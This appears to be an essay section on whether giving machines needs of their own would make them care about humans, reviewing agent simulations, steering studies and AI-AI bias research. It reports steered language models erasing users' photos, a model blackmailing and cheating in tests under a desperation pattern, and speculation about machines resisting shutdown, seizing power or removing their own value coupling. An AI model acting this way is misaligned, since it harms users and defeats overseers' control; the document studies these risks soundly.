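Animals' needs don't explain which of them people treat well. Similarity to humans explains part of the pattern, since people favour chimpanzees over fish and become more concerned about animals when they think of them as humanlike. But Wilks et al. found that even children preferred dogs to pigs, although the two species are equally distant relatives of humans and were chosen because they are similar in size, behaviour and intelligence.

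An animal's looks affect how much people care about it, in ways that have little to do with its likeness to humans. A butterfly is no more like a person than a wasp is, but it is prettier and doesn't sting. The oak's popularity suggests that people can feel protective of an organism that shows no sign of feeling anything in return.

Dependence helps explain people's devotion to pets, and it fits the finding that readers felt more concern for an injured puppy or dog than for an injured student. But a chicken in a shed depends on people for food, water, warmth and air, and people still kill it. Dependence may bring out concern mainly when someone knows the individual animal, or has no other use for it.

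An animal's usefulness to people can protect it or get it killed. A sheepdog and a lamb may rely on the same farmer, who needs both to make a living, but he needs the dog alive and can sell the lamb for meat.

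## Whether a vulnerable machine would care about humans

Humans share hunger, pain and fear with the animals they eat, yet usually put their own interests first. A machine with needs of its own might likewise put its interests ahead of humans', because it would live among vulnerable beings very different from itself.

Nobody has built a machine that is vulnerable the way an animal is. But some researchers have simulated simple agents that must keep up their energy, and others have studied pain-related patterns inside language models, the systems behind chatbots.

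### Agents with food to share

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their simplest simulation on monkeys that pass food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10 per cent chance of falling to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner. The simulation restarts if either agent stays at Low for ten steps in a row.

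The Possessor learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on its drive, a number that rises when its energy is low. The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. The first regulated only its own energy. The second did the same but could also see the Partner's energy. The third could not see the Partner's energy but was coupled to the Partner, so that half of the Partner's drive counted as its own. The fourth could see the Partner's energy and was also coupled to the Partner.

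The agent did not learn to share in the two versions without coupling, while both agents stayed alive in the two coupled versions. A coupled agent that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. A coupled agent that could see it gave food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low. So seeing the Partner's energy made the help more accurate, but gave the agent no reason to help.

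In a second simulation, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row and carry it to the Partner at the other. Possessors that only received information about the Partner's state kept both agents alive for about 350 steps, while coupled Possessors did so for about 2,100 to 2,800. A Partner that starts at its target energy and never eats dies after about 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling apparently let their Partners starve.

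The third simulation is a closer test of the argument that agents will protect those they depend on. Both agents could move and find food, but an accident occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent would eventually need a rescuer, yet agents without coupling didn't learn to rescue each other.

This is only weak evidence against the argument from dependence, because the agents gave very little weight to the distant future. A reward counted for 1 per cent less with each step of delay. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward that far away was worth about two-billionths of an immediate one. An agent that gave more weight to later rewards might have kept its rescuer alive.

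*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) provides some support for this. When simulated agents played against a partner that copied their last move, planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation, because the partner would repay it. But when two of the agents played each other, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation. Learning that a partner was cooperative helped a little, but much less than the weight the designers had given to the partner's welfare.

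In the earlier version of their work, Yoshida and Man concluded that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each agent's drive to regulate its own state. Their agents are therefore a counterexample to the claim that vulnerability is enough to make a machine care about others, at least if such simple programs count as vulnerable.

### One decision about food

A calculation for a single step of the food-sharing game shows what the coupling does. The researchers set the desirability of High energy at 0.95 and of Low energy at 0.05, and defined the drive as the negative logarithm of these numbers:

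drive at High = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

drive at Low = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

The coupled Possessor tries to reduce its own drive plus *w* times the Partner's, where *w* is the coupling weight. Suppose the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, its energy will certainly be High at the next step, but the Partner will stay hungry. If a fed Possessor passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.345. If a hungry Possessor passes the food, it stays hungry.

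| Possessor's state | Total drive if it eats | Total drive if it passes food |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 0.05 + 3.00*w* | 0.345 + 0.05*w* |
| Hungry | 0.05 + 3.00*w* | 3.00 + 0.05*w* |

The fed Possessor does better by passing food if *w* is greater than 0.1, and the hungry one only if *w* is greater than 1. The researchers set *w* to 0.5, so a fed Possessor would pass food and a hungry one would eat first. This calculation covers only one step. The simulated agents learned over many steps, and a hungry one could eat now and pass food at the next step.

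When the Possessor is fed, its threshold equals its risk of going hungry, no matter how bad hunger is, provided it is equally bad for both agents. Making both agents more vulnerable would therefore not make the Possessor more generous. If hunger became twice as bad for the Possessor alone, the threshold would double to 0.2, and the Possessor would need a stronger coupling to give the same help. With a coupling weight of zero, it would never share, however hungry either agent was.

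### When helping costs more energy

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller agent by hand so he could inspect every part. It plans ahead and chooses the actions it predicts will leave its own internal state in the best condition. In one test, the agent collected food at one end of a corridor and could carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. Without coupling, the agent ate the food, but with coupling, it delivered the food at the ninth step. It then ended with less energy than it had without coupling (0.605 instead of 0.745), while the partner ended with more (0.27 instead of 0.02).

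Sanyal then raised the amount of energy that living and moving used. When that amount was low, the agent helped at every coupling weight he tested from 0.25 to 1. When it was medium or high, the agent didn't help at any of them. So coupling doesn't guarantee help, even when the designer gives the partner's need as much weight as the agent's own. The agent didn't necessarily put itself first, though, because it may have had too little time or energy to complete a rescue.

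It also means designers can't choose a weight once and expect the same behaviour everywhere. In a one-step version of Sanyal's task, the agent began to share only above a weight of about 0.91, while 0.25 was enough in the corridor.

Sanyal says his work is not evidence of empathy or consciousness. The coupling was also the only way for information about the partner to affect his agent's decisions, so without the coupling the agent was bound to ignore the partner. A more complex agent might have other reasons to help.

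### Reading a partner built differently

A real agent can't look directly at another's internal state. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that other agents could observe. A fixed formula, the encoder, turned an agent's energy into its expression, much as hunger might show in an animal's face. The Possessor could see both its own energy and its own expression, so it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.

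This is the simplest form of self-simulation, and it works because both agents have identical encoders. The researchers compare the agents to animals of the same species, which express their feelings in similar ways.

A human's encoder would differ from the machine's. Suppose a machine slows down and goes quiet when its battery is low. If it learned to read others from its own behaviour, it might think a sleeping child was in danger and a man pacing in panic was fully charged. Its decoder would also output only energy levels, so it couldn't represent thirst, grief or loneliness. New mothers made a milder form of this mistake when they projected their own experiences onto other mothers.

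Such errors could make a coupled machine useless to the people it is supposed to help. When Sanyal fed his agent an incorrect reading of the partner's energy, it stopped helping altogether. But in Yoshida and Man's task with the row, coupled agents whose untrained decoders gave inaccurate readings still kept their partners alive for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average, although the results varied widely. The researchers don't know why these agents could still help. Perhaps an inaccurate reading is still useful if it changes when the partner's hunger changes.

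Engineers could avoid the problem by training the machine on human signals instead of its own. Language models already learn a great deal about human distress from text, though they don't need food or have faces. But if a machine can learn what people need this way, it doesn't have to be vulnerable for step 2 of the chain.

### How a machine's vulnerability would differ from ours

A machine might need electricity, cooling, spare parts and a network connection. These needs are roughly like human ones, but the resemblance is often superficial. A machine can switch off for a month and start again unharmed, whereas a person would die within days without water. If the machine judged our needs by its own, it might underestimate how urgent they are, just as people who had never felt pain underestimated how much a fall hurt when they heard no cry.

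Backups make the difference greater. If a machine can run again from yesterday's copy, it loses a day's memories and some hardware when its body is destroyed. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent as one that can enter a state from which no outside reset will bring it back. A machine with reliable backups might not meet this definition. They define that state within the agent's own model of the world, so the machine might still meet the definition if its designers hid the backups from it, but a capable machine would probably find out.

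The machine would also resemble its copies more than it would resemble us. A thousand copies would have the same needs, weaknesses and encoder, so its decoder would work perfectly on all of them. The human evidence on in-group bias partly suggests that empathy is stronger towards those like oneself. If so, the copies would benefit from the machine's empathy more than we would.

A machine would also have no parents or offspring and, unless someone designed one for it, no childhood. The caregiving account traces human concern to these relationships, and vulnerability alone would not provide them. Designers could raise the machine among people who responded to its needs, but whether it came to care about humans would then depend largely on the upbringing and on whether the machine could learn from it as a child does.

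Steps 4 and 5 become harder if people and machines need the same resources. Data centres already use electricity, water and land that people could use for something else. This problem also applies to machines that aren't vulnerable, because almost any goal takes resources. But a machine that needs power to survive has a permanent reason to secure it, and people would tend to face shortages just when the machine's own supply was in danger.

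Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may gain options in the short term by restricting others, but argue that this is often a mistake because cooperating agents can reach more possible futures together. This is plausible when the parties depend on each other, but a machine that could run its own power stations and factories would depend on us much less.

In the same theory, a vulnerable agent tries to increase its influence over the future, and Christov-Moore and colleagues note that greater influence can make it less vulnerable. An agent that succeeded would therefore gradually remove the condition that was supposed to make it care. It might end up like the kings Rousseau described, who had no pity for their subjects because they never expected to suffer as their subjects did.

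### Pain-like patterns in language models

Language models don't have a body to keep alive, so experiments on them can't directly test whether vulnerability leads to care. But these experiments can help test whether something that resembles pain makes an artificial system respond better to others, and they don't require assuming that the models feel anything.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, examined 25 models with internal workings that can be inspected. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for sentences about physical, emotional and social pain, and for control sentences about fear, anger, bodily sensations and neutral events. They subtracted the average for the controls from the average for pain, then removed some of the noise. The result is a "pain direction", a pattern that is more active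 when the text is about pain.

They then measured this pattern in 420 short conversations. It was more active than average when a user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model (+0.43 standard deviations), and less active when a user described their own suffering (−0.60). It was least active when the user was in physical pain (−1.43). Patterns for fear and negative emotion were more active when the user was suffering than when the user mistreated the model.

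If models understood others' pain with the same representation they use for their own, as Sutskever's remark about shared circuits might suggest, both kinds of conversation should have activated the pattern. But the conversations differed in more than who was suffering, because the model received insults while the users had migraines and bereavements. The pattern might also track the pain of whoever is about to speak. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested three of the models and found support for the difference between self and other in some early and middle layers, but contrary results in the late layers.

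Tagliabue and colleagues also steered models by adding the pain pattern to their activations while the models chose between two buttons. They had first trained the models not to give their standard denial of having feelings. The experiment was based on studies in which animals in pain choose painkillers, and some buttons offered to relieve the model's pain at a user's expense. This table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B chose the first option over the second when neither button offered relief.

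| First option | Second option | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random pattern | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the user's photos | Flip a switch that does nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Erase the user's photos | Switch on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Erase the user's photos | Erase the user's spam | 94% | 61% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
| Erase its own weights | Flip a switch that does nothing | 75% | 58% | 9% | 21% | 5% |
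| Give the user a false answer | Give an accurate answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The other results contradict the idea that the model hurt the user to escape its own pain. The steered model chose to delete the photos less often when pressing the button was supposed to bring relief (55 per cent) than when it wasn't (75 per cent). It also pressed a harmless relief button less often than the unsteered model did (56 compared with 86 per cent). And it was just as likely to delete its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, as the user's photos.

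When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button for both on 52 per cent of prompts, so it did not clearly prefer harm either. The pattern seems to disrupt the model's usual avoidance of harm without making it selfish or cruel in the ordinary sense.

These effects came from one family of models and appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths. In 140 conversations where users mistreated the model but the researchers added nothing to its activations, it never chose the harmful button in 560 attempts, so the study doesn't show that insulting a chatbot makes it dangerous. Even so, the steering results show that an activation pattern can be related to pain and harm to the self without making the system gentler towards anyone.

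Ferrara reproduced the harmful choices and tested whether models could report the injected pattern. Qwen 2.5 32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a simple statistical test could identify the pattern from the model's activations almost perfectly. Models learned to report it after special training. A state can also affect people's behaviour without their being able to name it, as in alexithymia, but the comparison is loose because nobody knows whether the model felt anything. Asking a machine about its state might not reveal one that was changing how it treated people.

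Other internal patterns behave more like needs. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that positive and negative patterns influenced the later choices of seven models, even when all the visible text was the same. When they gave a model tools to steer itself, it regularly removed a negative state they had imposed, but did not tend to give itself a positive one. This is closer to step 1 of the chain, in which an agent registers how it is doing and acts on it. They found almost no effect on choice in a model that had not yet been trained on people's preferences, so that training may have created the link. The result concerns how models regulate their own states, so it doesn't show that they would mind someone else's.

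In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported on emotion-related patterns in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening a pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening one for calm made such misconduct less likely. The model learned these patterns largely from human writing, so they don't prove that it has needs. But if a machine's unmet needs activated similar patterns, it might behave worse just when step 5 requires it to put someone else first.

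### Whether models favour other AI

Language models can also provide some evidence about step 6, because they already have to choose between humans and other AI systems. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) asked models to recommend one of two products, one with an advertisement written by a person and the other with an advertisement written by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 advertisement 87 to 88 per cent of the time. Human raters preferred GPT-4's advertisements 28 per cent of the time.

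This looks like in-group bias, but the models had no information about who wrote the advertisements, and they may have just liked the style. Models from other companies liked GPT-4's writing about as much as GPT-4 did. A later analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference for a model's own writing in these data. The human raters were research assistants in a small preliminary study, and they preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers to those written by people. The models tested are now old.

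Still, a shared taste could harm people even without loyalty. If AI systems make more decisions about what to buy or whom to hire, people who write in their own words may lose business to those who use a model.

Studies that tell models who they are dealing with have had less consistent results. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models were most inclined to favour their own group when other AI systems agreed on an answer, but they did not discount an answer that humans agreed on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared models' stated trust in humans and algorithms with the choices the models made after seeing examples of each one's performance. The two methods gave conflicting results.

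All this evidence is about whose text or advice models favour, not whom they would help if helping left them worse off, so it doesn't establish that AI systems care about one another. But it is a reason to test whether a machine with needs would give more weight to another machine's shortage of power than to a human's shortage of food.

### Choosing whom the machine cares about

Supporters of vulnerable machines can reply that many of these problems come from copying human nature too closely. People didn't choose whose suffering would affect them, but engineers can design a machine to be affected by the suffering of all humans, including strangers and members of rival groups. They can give a stranger's suffering more weight than most people would. They can also leave out the fatigue that makes a nurse withdraw and the pleasure a football fan takes in a rival's pain.

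This is the strongest part of their case. The simulations show that coupling can change what an agent does, and designers need not reproduce human favouritism. But designers would still have to decide what counts as a human need and how the machine should measure it. In the simulations, energy is a single number, but a person may want to fast, climb a dangerous mountain or be left alone.

Designers would also have to account for how many humans and copies of the machine need help. Suppose a machine is coupled to every human and every copy of itself with a weight of 0.5. With the drives from the food-sharing game, feeding one hungry human would reduce its total drive by about 1.5, and feeding two hungry copies would reduce it by about 3, so it would feed the copies. To make it put one human before a thousand copies, designers would need to give the human's need more than a thousand times the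 weight of each copy's, or leave the copies out of the total.

A very high weight has its own drawback, because a machine that always gives its energy away may soon be unable to help anyone. In the corridor task, the agent's own losses rose sharply at the largest weight Sanyal tested.

A more serious problem is that coupling makes another's need count as the machine's own discomfort, which the machine can end without helping. In Yoshida and Man's experiments with a decoder, the coupled agent responded to the need it inferred from the Partner's expression, and it could change that expression only by feeding the Partner. A more capable machine might make people look content, avoid seeing those who didn't, or interfere with its own decoder.

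The machine might even remove the coupling. Sanyal's planner judges actions by the agent's own predicted state, so if it could set the coupling weight to zero, it might favor doing so whenever the partner was in distress. A machine that aimed directly at people's welfare would have a reason not to, because it would predict that people would fare worse once it stopped helping them. Designers could try to forbid such changes, but the prohibition would then be protecting people from a machine that still had a reason to remove the coupling to reduce its own distress.

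### What the machine's own needs would add

If designers have to build in concern for humans, it is unclear why they should also give the machine needs. In the food-sharing game, only the Possessor's own hunger counts against sharing, so a coupled Possessor that never got hungry would pass food to a hungry Partner at any weight above zero.

A machine's own needs might still help in other ways. A machine that looked after its body could go on helping for longer, although one that wanted people to be safe would already have a reason to keep itself working. Its needs might also give it a rough idea of what it means to lack something. As the decoder shows, that idea would help most with partners built like the machine.

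If Damasio is right that feeling requires a living body or something close to one, vulnerability might determine whether a machine feels concern or only acts as if it does. This would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks real care must involve feeling. Engineers would also have created something that could suffer and might reasonably object to being switched off. It would not necessarily treat the people it looked after any better than a machine without feelings would.

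The best remaining argument is that a vulnerable machine might apply its built-in concern more sensibly than an invulnerable one in unfamiliar situations. Designers can't foresee every way a person might need help, and Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents that must keep themselves going in an unpredictable world will learn models of themselves and others that work in new circumstances.

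Researchers could test this by building two machines with the same coupling to people, giving only one of them needs of its own, and comparing how they behave in situations that were not in their training. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal made that comparison, because all their coupled agents had to maintain their own energy.
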